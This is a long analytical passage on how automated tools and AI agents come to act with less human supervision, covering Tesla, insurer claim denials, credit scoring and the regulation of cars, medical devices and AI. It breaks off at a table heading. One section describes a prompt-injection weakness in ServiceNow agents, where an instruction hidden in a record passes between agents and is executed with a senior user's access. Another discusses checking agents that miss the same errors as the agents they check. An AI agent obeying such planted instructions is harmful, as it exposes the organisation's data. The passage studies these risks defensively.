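Replacing steering-wheel prompts with cabin-camera monitoring requires less of the driver, but it could still improve supervision if the monitoring is strict enough.

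In a letter to Tesla dated 26 July 2023, the US regulator NHTSA (2023) wrote that it had recently learned of a setting that let drivers use Autopilot for extended periods without a prompt to apply force to the steering wheel. Tesla had introduced the setting to consumer vehicles, and it seemed to remove the prompt without putting another check in its place. NHTSA feared that more drivers would try to activate the setting now that the public knew about it, and that this "could lead to greater driver inattention".

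In the letter, NHTSA stated a concern but made no finding. It did not yet know how many customers could use the setting, or whether any had crashed with it on. It ordered Tesla to answer under oath by 25 August, with penalties of up to $26,315 a day for failing to respond properly. Tesla had to say when the update reached its engineers' cars and its customers' cars, and how many cars in each group had the setting enabled. It also had to explain how long Autopilot would run without a prompt, why it had put the software in customers' cars, and what it had learned from driving with it. NHTSA also asked for reports of any crashes and near misses.

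A safety review before release would have examined much the same issues. By then, NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot for almost two years, and since June 2022 it had been examining specifically how the cars kept drivers engaged. Tesla could still change that part of the system without asking first.

Tesla has also taken related software beyond Level 2. In June 2025 it began offering taxi rides in Austin, Texas, in self-driving cars with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began running some of them without the employee. Tesla chose to operate the taxis without a driver, in a limited area and with remote staff, so this is not drift in itself, but it needs a safety argument that doesn't rely on anyone on board to supervise.

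That argument does not apply to a customer's car on a road outside the area, with no remote staff. But customers may not see the difference. Someone who has watched an empty Tesla drive through Austin has a fairly good reason to think that his own car, with similar software, can drive itself for a minute or two. So a release for one group of cars could lower the detection rate in another group whose software has not changed.

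### The case for updating quickly

Many updates make a system safer, and fully reassessing each one would leave people exposed to known faults for longer. In early 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars because FSD Beta could roll through stop signs, and it removed the behaviour with a software update. In a December 2023 recall, it used an update to add driver alerts to about two million cars. That update was meant to reduce the cars' autonomy in practice, so a rule that delayed it would have left that autonomy too high for longer.

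The 737 MAX gives some idea of how long a full reassessment can take. The aircraft was grounded in the United States for about 20 months, from March 2019 to November 2020, so MCAS could not hurt anyone there in that time. When people keep using a faulty product during a review, the fault can go on causing harm. If it causes two serious crashes a month and the developer has a fix ready, 12 crashes will happen during a six-month review of the fix. The review would have to prevent more than 12 to be worth the wait.

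Review seems unlikely to be worth the wait for a repair that leaves the driver's job as it was. For an update that removes a prompt, waiting is mostly an inconvenience, and the review might well be worth it. The strongest objection to reviewing every update is therefore much weaker for updates that require less of the person. But developers often put both kinds of change in the same release.

Step-by-step approval has a good record in aviation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review notes that, over five years, airliners worldwide had one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. A committee set up by the US transportation secretary asked a range of experts whether certifying the Boeing 737 MAX as a new aircraft would have made it safer, and reported that all of them said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this conclusion "utterly incorrect", because a new certificate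 would have required more modern systems for alerting the crew. The committee still wanted reviews to consider the effect of multiple changes over time.

If Boeing and the FAA had reassessed the whole aircraft in 2016, they might have rated an MCAS failure "major" again if they still assumed that pilots respond within seconds. That assumption was standard in the industry, although the joint review found no studies to support it. The review's members did think that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The most direct test would have been to put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator and make the 2.5-degree version of MCAS malfunction without warning them.

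## How a tool gains autonomy when its output feeds another system

Boeing and Tesla changed their own products, but a tool can also gain autonomy without any change by its maker, when the organisation using it changes what happens to its output. If the next step in the process acts on the tool's recommendation automatically, or a person passes it on without reading it, the tool is in effect making the decision instead of advising the person who makes it.

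### A thousand cases a day

Suppose a tool ranks 1,000 benefit applications a day from clearly eligible to clearly ineligible and marks those with uncertain results. At first, a caseworker reads and decides every one. She nearly always agrees with the tool, so after a few months her employer sends her only the 5 percent marked uncertain, and a payment system acts on the tool's results for the rest. The tool now decides 950 cases a day without human review. Its code and accuracy haven't changed, so retesting it would not reveal that it has more autonomy.

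Suppose the tool gets 20 of the 1,000 cases wrong, half of those errors are among the uncertain cases, and the caseworker catches 80 percent of the errors in the cases she reads.

| | She reads all 1,000 | She reads the uncertain 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the tool settles alone | 0 | 950 |
| Errors in the cases she reads | 20 | 10 |
| Errors she catches | 16 | 8 |
| Errors that get through | 4 | 12 |

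Three times as many errors get through, although neither the tool nor the caseworker has got worse. The overall detection rate is the share of errors that reach her multiplied by the share of those she catches, so it has dropped from 0.8 to 0.4. Even if she caught every error in the 50 cases, ten would get through. To do as well as before, at least 16 of the 20 errors would have to be among the uncertain cases. The safety argument now depends on whether the uncertain label picks out the errors. This made no difference when she read every case, and the original assessment may never have tested it.

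The new arrangement could be better. With 1,000 cases in an eight-hour day, she had 29 seconds for each, and with 50 she has nearly ten minutes. If she was skimming before and caught only 30 percent of the errors, 14 got through each day, more than the 12 that get through now. Her employer can't tell whether the change helped without knowing how many errors she used to catch and how many of them carry the uncertain label. It is unlikely to find out later, because nobody reads the other 950 cases any more. The 5 percent is also a setting, and lowering it to 2 percent would let another 30 cases a day through without her review.

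### When a credit score counts as a decision

The EU's highest court has dealt with a similar arrangement. SCHUFA, a private German company, tells its business customers how likely people are to pay their debts. It calculates a score by grouping a person with others who have similar characteristics, on the assumption that they will behave alike. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the proceedings as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not disclose the factors it used or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. SCHUFA added that its customers made the actual decisions.

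In 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse, who turned her down in 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). That article gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 would not apply to SCHUFA's score if the lender alone had made a decision.

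In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the judges held that the score can itself be the decision. They went through three conditions:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. All sides accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was "profiling", a form of automated processing that the article names.
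- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, too low a score leads to a refusal in almost all cases.

The judges also considered what would happen if the score were only a preparatory step. SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic to OQ, because it would have made no decision. The lender would have to explain, but it generally doesn't have the information, so OQ could not get the explanation she had a right to.

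Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless a contract requires it, a national law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the credit agency must comply, not just the lender.

Under the CJEU's judgment, whether a credit score counts as a decision depends on how lenders use it. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the score counted as one because the court found that lenders refused applicants with low scores almost automatically. The same score could then be a decision at one bank and advice at another that regularly lends to people with low scores. The CJEU's test is close to the effective level because it considers actual use, which SAE International's driving levels ignore. A bank employee's signature on each refusal would not obviously change the result.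 But the judges gave no figure for how heavily a lender must rely on a score, and a scoring company may not know how its customers use its product.

According to the law firm Michalsons, the case went back to Wiesbaden for a ruling on whether a German exemption allows this kind of scoring. The CJEU ruled on automated credit assessment again in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The judges held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used the personal data, and that a bare formula would not be enough. If the company claims trade secrecy, a court or regulator must see the material and weigh the competing interests, so it would now be much harder to refuse a request from someone in OQ's position.

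### Cigna and the doctor who pushes the button

In two American insurance disputes, the software's output formally goes through an employee before it becomes a decision. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 on a system called PxDx at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. PxDx is a technically simple system that checks each claim against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna will pay for a given test or treatment. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the system flags the claim for denial and a company doctor signs off. Former Cigna doctors said they signed off on denials in batches without opening the patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one of them said.

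According to company documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours. The time allowed on Cigna's internal dashboards for approving a treatment in advance was four minutes, according to a later ProPublica article, and medical directors complained that even this was too short to do a good job. At four minutes each, the 300,000 denials would have taken 20,000 hours, the full-time work of nearly 60 doctors over the two months.

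Cigna could not have made these decisions if each had needed a proper review. Reviewing and denying a claim could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying for cheap tests made more sense. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the list, told ProPublica that manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it was paying every claim for the test without review. It estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. It also expected only 5 percent of people to appeal a PxDx denial.

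Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also pointed out that PxDx reviews take place after treatment, so they affect who pays and not whether a patient gets care. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing, Cigna says that the figure of 1.2 seconds is inaccurate and that its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial.

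Part of this defence is reasonable. If a policy covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists a different one, a doctor may have little left to judge. The defence is weaker for patients who don't fit the list. Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor looked more closely at the file but upheld the refusal because he had no previously documented deficiency. An independent reviewer decided in his favour seven months after the test.

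Patients sued Cigna in 2023. Under the plan's terms, a medical director decides whether care is medically necessary. Cigna read those terms as allowing an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge found that this reading conflicts with the plain language of the plan.

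At that stage the judge had to take the patients' allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. He dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. He also removed three of the six plaintiffs from the remaining claims, because Cigna had produced evidence that PxDx never handled their cases and the three plaintiffs offered none to the contrary. By August 2026 two named plaintiffs were left, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties proposed to argue until March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. A similar suit is under way in Connecticut.

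### nH Predict and the 1 percent target

The other dispute concerns nH Predict, a tool from naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth. It compares a patient who has left hospital with a database of about six million others and projects how many days of rehabilitation the patient will need. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) relays reporting by the health news outlet STAT on naviHealth's internal documents, which set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the projected days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

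For a projected stay of 20 days, 1 percent is about five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, staff had more freedom in single cases, but they would have to offset each extra week for one patient with shorter stays for others. Either way, staff had to match the estimate too closely to treat it as just advice.

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, at age 91. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The complaint alleges that about 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so 90 percent is not the tool's error rate, though it has circulated online as one. If both figures are right, appeals corrected only about 18 of every 10,000 denials,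 so they are a very weak substitute for review beforehand.

UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions. The surviving claims, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, rest on insurance documents that promised clinical staff and physicians would make those decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a US Senate report which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase fits the plaintiffs' account, but UnitedHealth began using the tool and naviHealth's management at the same time, and either could have caused it.

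In the same order, from March 2026, the court told UnitedHealth to produce documents on whether its developers designed nH Predict to replace physicians' decisions, and on how the company evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. UnitedHealth did not have to hand over the source code. According to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the two sides were still arguing in August over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, and expert reports and the request to certify a class were still to come. No court has yet decided who or what made the coverage decisions.

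Both insurers reportedly made human review ineffective, but in different ways. Cigna's doctors had almost no time to notice an error. A naviHealth employee might have noticed that a patient needed another week, but acting on it would have counted against her. A quota can therefore cause even attentive, well-trained staff to catch almost no errors. Staffing plans and performance targets thus help determine how work is divided between person and system, though a technical assessment of the software would be unlikely to include them.

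### Agents that instruct other agents

When one AI agent passes its output to another, there may be no employee even nominally assigned to review it. Suppose a retailer uses one supplier's agent to read customers' complaints and another supplier's agent to issue refunds. The second supplier tested its agent assuming that an employee would tell it whom to pay and how much, but here the complaints agent sends that instruction. The refund agent receives the same kind of message as in the tests and responds the same way, although nobody has judged whether the customer is owed anything. The first supplier may have assessed its agent as a tool for writing summaries.

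Now Assist, from the business software company ServiceNow, lets a customer's agents find each other and share out work. In November 2025 the security firm AppOmni described how, under the default settings, an outsider or junior employee could hide an instruction in an ordinary record. If a more senior employee then asked a harmless agent to process the record, that agent could pass the instruction to a more powerful one, which would copy or change data using the senior employee's access rights. ServiceNow said the agents were working as intended, and it updated its documentation.

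AppOmni's researchers were demonstrating a weakness, not reporting an attack on a customer. The weakness was the assumption that an instruction comes from the person whose access rights the agent is using. That assumption is safe while the person types each request, but not once agents take instructions from one another and from whatever text they read.

A company could require a person to approve each handover, but this slows the process because people work much more slowly than machines. If a task needs 30 handovers of two seconds each, the chain finishes in a minute. A person who takes two minutes over each approval adds an hour. Approval then takes up more than 98 percent of the total time, so anyone who wants to speed up the process will start with the approvals.

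The obvious replacement is another agent that checks the first. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains why this may protect less than it appears to. Let *b* be the probability that the working agent makes an error on a given task, and *t* the probability that the checking agent misses it. Averaged over all tasks, the share of errors that escape both is

E[*b* × *t*] = E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

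E stands for the average. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two agents tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose 10 tasks in 100 are hard, each agent fails on half of the hard ones, and neither ever fails on the rest. Each agent then fails on 5 percent of tasks overall. If their failures were unrelated, 0.25 percent of tasks would end in an undetected error. Instead, 2.5 percent do, ten times as many, because both agents fail only on the hard tasks.

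The two agents may share blind spots even if they come from different suppliers, since both may build on the same base model or have learned from much the same public data. Ghanem cites two 2026 preprints that found coding agents often failing together. He treats the broader claim that agents which build, defend and test software share blind spots as a hypothesis that nobody has yet measured directly. He also notes that conventional program analysers and mathematical proofs can independently check for the kinds of error they cover.

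Some systems do well with no people involved. In the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, whose rules banned human help, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted patches for 68 percent of those. The organisers could count what the systems missed because they had a full list of the flaws, whereas a retailer has no such list of the refunds it should have refused.

### What each company knows

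Working out whether a chain is safe requires facts that different organisations hold:

| | Usually knows | Often does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Component maker | How the tool works and how often it errs in tests | What customers do with its output |
| Integrator, who connects the components | Which outputs trigger an action without review | How the tool's errors are distributed |
| Deploying organisation | How many reviewers it has, their targets and their time per case | How the tool reaches its results |

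The benefit office in the first example would need information from every row. The maker could test how many errors are labeled uncertain, the integrator set the 5 percent rule, and only the office could find out how many errors its caseworker catches. Each could honestly report that its own part works as specified.

The CJEU put the duty on SCHUFA, the company that knew how the score worked. This helps a person who wants an explanation, but it does less to establish whether anyone at the bank reviews the score, which SCHUFA may be unable to check. The American suits are against the insurers, who control the staffing and the targets. But the UnitedHealth claims depend on what the company promised its members, and an insurer that never promised that a physician would decide would be harder to sue on that ground.

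Even when one company owns both systems, its staff may not combine what they know about them. A former Cigna official who helped conceive PxDx told ProPublica that his team thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone" and sent the idea to the company's lawyers, who approved it. Cigna later tracked how many PxDx cases each doctor cleared every month, which showed how fast the doctors were working. The lawyers could not have seen those figures when they approved the idea.

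The integrator is the easiest party to overlook, and may be a contractor or a few people in the IT department. Neither the SCHUFA case nor the insurance suits depended on a separate integrator's duties, though the integrator is often the one who turns advice into action. The EU AI Act places duties on companies that change a system's purpose, but connecting a tool to an automatic next step may not change its stated purpose. In the refund example, the retailer or its contractor may be the only one who knows that both agents are in the same chain.

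## When the law treats a system as having changed class

The benefit office in the earlier example let its ranking tool settle 950 cases a day, and the tool's maker did nothing. Whether a step like that changes a system's legal class depends on whether the class is based on the maker's conduct or the user's. Under US vehicle safety law, European vehicle approval, US medical device law and the EU AI Act, the maker's design and claims mostly determine a system's class. Careless use can lead to a recall or a warning letter, but it rarely changes the system's class.

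### American cars, which nobody approves

In the United States, a carmaker certifies that its own cars meet the federal safety standards and puts them on sale, and NHTSA checks afterwards. In Europe, an authority has to approve the model first. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, stresses this difference in explaining its approval of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD).

Federal standards do not sort cars by SAE level, and no federal official confirms the level a maker chooses. NHTSA's closing summary of EA22-002, an investigation that covered 956 crashes, presents Level 2 as Tesla's own description of Autopilot. The label still has legal effects in some states. California's permit rules for autonomous vehicles start at Level 3, so Tesla does not need a permit under them to sell FSD there. Sleeping while FSD drives can get a Californian a citation, but it does not bring the car under the permit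 rules, because the car's level depends on its design.

NHTSA deals with such drivers through the law on defects. A maker must recall cars with a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and a car can be defective because it doesn't allow for how people really use it. This principle goes back to a 1975 appeals court ruling on General Motors pickup trucks. Their wheels broke, often under heavy campers, and the company blamed the owners for overloading the trucks. The court held that failures count towards a defect even if they result from owner abuse, as long as the abuse was reasonably foreseeable. In a 2016 enforcement bulletin, NHTSA applied the same idea to automation. A system that lets drivers give up control may pose an unreasonable risk if it does not allow for a distracted driver who suddenly has to take over.

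NHTSA followed this reasoning in its Autopilot investigation, EA22-002. It found a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and concluded that the gap "led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". Tesla had already recalled the cars by then. Autopilot was given more warnings, but its automation level stayed the same.

NHTSA can respond to drift without reclassifying anything, but it tends to respond late. The law lets it act before anyone is hurt, but it has to show that a risk exists, and for Autopilot most of the evidence came from crashes. A maker must report a defect within five working days of deciding that there is one. NHTSA's 2021 standing order also told makers to report serious crashes in which a Level 2 system had been on in the 30 seconds before impact. Neither rule requires a maker to report data showing only that drivers are watching the road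 less than they used to.

### A European category that depends on supervision

European countries approve systems like FSD under the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). The regulation covers "driver control assistance systems", which steer and control speed while a driver supervises, and treats them all as Level 2. The driver remains responsible throughout.

The introduction to Regulation 171 warns that the better a system is, the more drivers will trust it and the less they will supervise it over time, "even to the point of confusing the system with fully automated driving". Makers must therefore take effective measures against reasonably foreseeable misuse. The car has to monitor the driver's hands or eyes, give warnings, and stop if the driver does not respond. The introduction also acknowledges that such monitors cannot directly detect when a driver is watching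 the road but thinking about something else.

The approval covers a vehicle type, which UNECE defines by the system's design and by the vehicle features that significantly affect its performance. The maker must tell the approval authority about every change to the type. The authority can then extend the approval, ask for more tests first, or require a new approval. In the United States, by contrast, NHTSA found out about Tesla's hands-off setting only after the cars had it.

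The definition does not cover drivers' habits, so a change in them is not a modification. An authority could still argue that widespread inattention proves the maker's measures against misuse ineffective, which would mean that the cars no longer meet the requirements. It can withdraw an approval on that ground, although the provisions for doing so seem to have been written mainly for faulty production.

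To make this argument, the authority would need data about drivers, but the original regulation requires makers to report little of it. Makers must report serious crashes as soon as practical. Once a year they must report the distance driven with the system on, how often the system switched itself off, and how often a car went into its emergency response because the driver seemed unavailable. They do not have to report the number of attention warnings. The Tesla drivers in the IIHS trial received thousands of warnings, and a yearly report would include only those, if any, that a driver ignored until the car began its emergency response.

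The driver assistance category has been growing. The original text of UN R171 left the rules for manoeuvres started by the system blank. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), a second series of amendments would allow these manoeuvres off the highway and during periods when the system does not ask for hands on the wheel, and would tighten driver monitoring. At a UN working party meeting in January 2026, Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but warned that the other changes might bring driver assistance "too close" to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each phase added use cases and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*. The working party adopted the draft and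 sent it on for a vote in June.

The effect is similar to that of Tesla's updates. The system does more under each version of the rules, but its class and the driver's formal duty don't change.

### The Dutch approval and the vote in Brussels

On 10 April 2026, RDW became the first EU authority to approve Tesla's FSD. Parts of the system did not fit the existing rules, so Tesla combined Regulation 171 with exemptions for new technology under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026), an applicant for these exemptions must show at least the level of safety that the current requirements provide. One departure from the existing rules was that FSD does not need the driver's continuous physical participation. Cars already on the market could let drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways, but FSD also allows this on other roads.

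The evidence was far more extensive than anything a US regulator sees before a launch. Electrek (2026) lists 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, more than 13,000 ride-alongs with customers, 4,500 track scenarios and 400 compliance requirements. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate in June, says that the authority spent more than 3,000 hours on its own tests and had its data experts check Tesla's statistics.

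Most of this is better evidence of how often the system makes mistakes than of how often the driver notices them. Yet a Traficom specialist called monitoring and intervention by the driver "the system's primary means of risk management". He also saw reasons why they might fail: a driver with his hands in his lap first has to move them to a wheel that may be turning, and because the system sometimes reacts faster than a person could, the driver has to anticipate its mistakes as well as respond to them.

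RDW's figures from after the approval are also inconclusive. By the time of its June explanation, nearly 40,000 Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That is about 600 kilometres per car in just over two months. Disengagement took time to appear among the Volvo drivers in the IIHS and MIT trial, and two months of light use is too short to rule out disengagement that develops over a year.

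RDW seems to have allowed for this. It has temporarily raised the reporting frequency from yearly to monthly, and it can order measures if it finds the data concerning. But outsiders cannot check what RDW assumed about drivers, because its assessment has been confidential since 2024 at Tesla's request, as Popa reports. In describing its conclusion, RDW called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April because of the strict monitoring, but "at least as safe" in June, which is all the exemption requires.

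The certificate was at first valid only in the Netherlands, but other member states could recognise it. By mid-September, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had done so without tests of their own, relying on one authority's judgement about Dutch drivers even though their roads were different. In June, Finland's agency was still examining slippery roads, overtaking on bends and speeding, and it did not recognise the approval until 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026).

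Larger states bargained for changes. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Germany's transport ministry called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading because the system does not take over the whole driving task. The introduction to Regulation 171 advises makers not to use marketing terms that national authorities have deemed misleading. Tesla offered to call the system Tesla Assisted Driving. It also agreed to let drivers set the car to exceed the speed limit by at most 10 percent, down from 50 percent in the approved version. Tesla kept a section headed "Die Zukunft ist autonom" (the future is autonomous) on its German website, and it kept the old name in the United States.

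According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), RDW assessed and approved these changes, decided that the certificate did not need amending because the original conditions still applied, and informed nine other countries. This decision is easy to accept for an update that lowers speeds, but the same procedure would apply to one that asked less of the driver. Whether RDW then required new tests would depend on how much it thought the driver's attention mattered.

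EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the population. The outcome is still open as of 5 December 2026, because the committee meeting was postponed to 15 December (The Star, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026). France, an early critic, announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) adds that Tesla had tightened its driver monitoring after pressure from France, Germany and others, and that a rejection would invalidate the national approvals. The committee may not vote on the 15th. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, calls a vote that day possible in its *Q&A* (2026), and Jakobi writes in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission wants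 further safety changes before any approval.

If the committee approves, the Commission must also adapt the general rules to the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every maker could use the technology. Hands-free city driving would then be an ordinary feature of a Level 2 car.

### Medical software and what its maker intends

Under US medical device law, a product's class depends largely on its intended use, which FDA's regulations define as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for the labelling. "Objective" means that a firm's conduct counts, whatever its staff privately had in mind. FDA can infer intent from labels, advertisements, remarks by sales staff, the product's design and the circumstances in which the firm sells it.

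Suppose a company has clearance for a program that flags urgent brain scans and moves them to the top of a radiologist's list. The radiologist still reads every scan, so the program only affects the order. If a salesman tells a hospital that unflagged scans need only a glance, his remark is evidence of a new intended use that the clearance does not cover.

Suppose nobody at the company says anything like that, but its usage logs show that radiologists spend four seconds on each scan the software does not flag. In 2021 FDA amended its regulation to make clear that a firm is not considered to intend a new use of a lawfully marketed device "based solely on" its knowledge that health care providers use it that way. US law lets doctors use such a device off label, meaning for purposes FDA has not reviewed. If knowledge alone were enough to establish intent, a doctor's lawful choice could put the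 maker in breach.

Because of the word "solely", FDA could weigh the logs together with other evidence, such as a new button that hides every scan the program did not flag. But it is doubtful whether a hasty reading is a new use, because the patients, the disease and the program's output are the same as before, and only the radiologist's attention has changed. Software that is exempt from device regulation because clinicians can review its reasons is in a similar position, since that exemption also depends on what the maker intends.

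Some programs scan brain images for a blocked large artery, a cause of severe strokes, and alert a specialist to look at the patient sooner. They are meant to set priorities while the usual reading of the images goes ahead. In April 2022, FDA wrote to health care providers that some of them might not know this, and warned that they could miss diagnoses if they used the programs in place of a full reading. The programs stayed in the same legal class, even though FDA was concerned that users might be relying on them for more than setting priorities.

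Most moderate-risk devices reach the market through a 510(k), a submission that compares the product with one already on sale. A maker that later changes its device needs a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in intended use. The maker usually decides this itself and keeps its reasoning on file. Under FDA's 2017 guidance on software changes, makers should compare the new version with the one FDA last cleared and consider the cumulative effect of all changes since. In the earlier example of ten small updates, this comparison would show the combined loss of human input. Of the rules in these four regimes, this one most clearly addresses gradual change through updates, though a maker can still misjudge the total.

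Since December 2022, Congress has also let FDA authorise some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and their risks and benefits. For example, a plan might allow a company to retrain its scan program on images from new scanners if the program still finds at least 95 percent of bleeds in a fixed test set. Updates within the plan need no new submission, but they must stay within the program's intended use. A company could not use a plan to turn a program that sorts scans into one that reads them.

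However, a fixed test set measures only the program. If the retrained version makes fewer errors and radiologists respond by checking less, every update could pass its test while the harm rate goes up. The FDA could ask for such a plan to include data on users, which would be sensible for some products.

After a device goes on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to, generally within 30 days. This includes cases involving user error. Hospitals have reporting duties too. But when a radiologist overlooks a bleed that the software also missed, the hospital may well record a human error without considering the software.

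### The EU AI Act and the provider's stated purpose

The AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU law, as many medical devices do, or because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. The listed purposes include assessing people's creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits. Cars remain largely under vehicle approval law.

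The "intended purpose" is the use, including its context and conditions, that the provider (usually the developer) specifies in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. An instruction that a caseworker must read every file can therefore be part of the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that results from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The chain of refund agents described earlier would fit this definition. A provider of a high-risk system has to include such misuse in its risk management. Foreseeable misuse does not make a system high-risk, though, so a provider whose system is outside that class does not have this duty.

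Article 6(3) makes this boundary important. A system with a purpose on the list is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The exemption covers systems intended for one of four kinds of task:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
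- detecting patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment
- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing or translating files

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before the sale and register the system, and an authority that doubts the claim can investigate.

A tool might summarise benefit applications to help a caseworker find her way around each file. The provider reasonably calls this preparatory. After a year, the caseworker decides most cases from the summary without opening the file, so someone can miss out on a benefit because the summary left out a detail. The tool now materially influences the outcome. But all four exempt tasks are defined by what the system is "intended" to do, and the provider's intention has not changed. The exemption arguably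 lapses anyway, because its basic condition is the absence of significant risk. The text does not settle this, and the provider may not know how the caseworker uses the tool.

Article 25 covers changes by someone other than the original provider. A company that deploys a system, or any third party, takes on the provider's duties in three situations:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
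- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

A modification is "substantial" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Substantial modifications require a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider set out in advance do not count as substantial, much as under the FDA's change control plans.

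If the benefit office connected the summarising tool to its payment system, so that certain summaries triggered a refusal, it would probably have changed the tool's purpose and become its provider. The original provider would then have to cooperate and hand over technical information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a conversion. The danger to applicants may be just as great if the caseworker simply stops opening files, but then there is no act to which Article 25 could apply.

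Once a system is classed as high-risk, the Act comes closer to covering drift than the other regimes. The system's design must help its overseers remain aware of automation bias. The deploying organisation must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, monitor how the system works, and inform the provider of risks. The provider must collect data on performance throughout the system's life and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. An office that gives a reviewer three seconds per case would have trouble showing that it had met its oversight duty. But these duties apply only to systems already classed as high-risk, and "performance" could mean only the accuracy of the output, not the quality of the review.

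Most of these duties do not apply yet. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the duties for the uses in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then generally stay outside the high-risk rules until someone significantly changes their design, though those that public authorities use have a separate deadline. A private lender's older system would therefore not come under the rules just because people gradually supervised it less. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines on classification with practical examples.

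### The same lapse under four sets of rules

| | What fixes the class | Whose act can change it | What evidence counts | Who must report or reassess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
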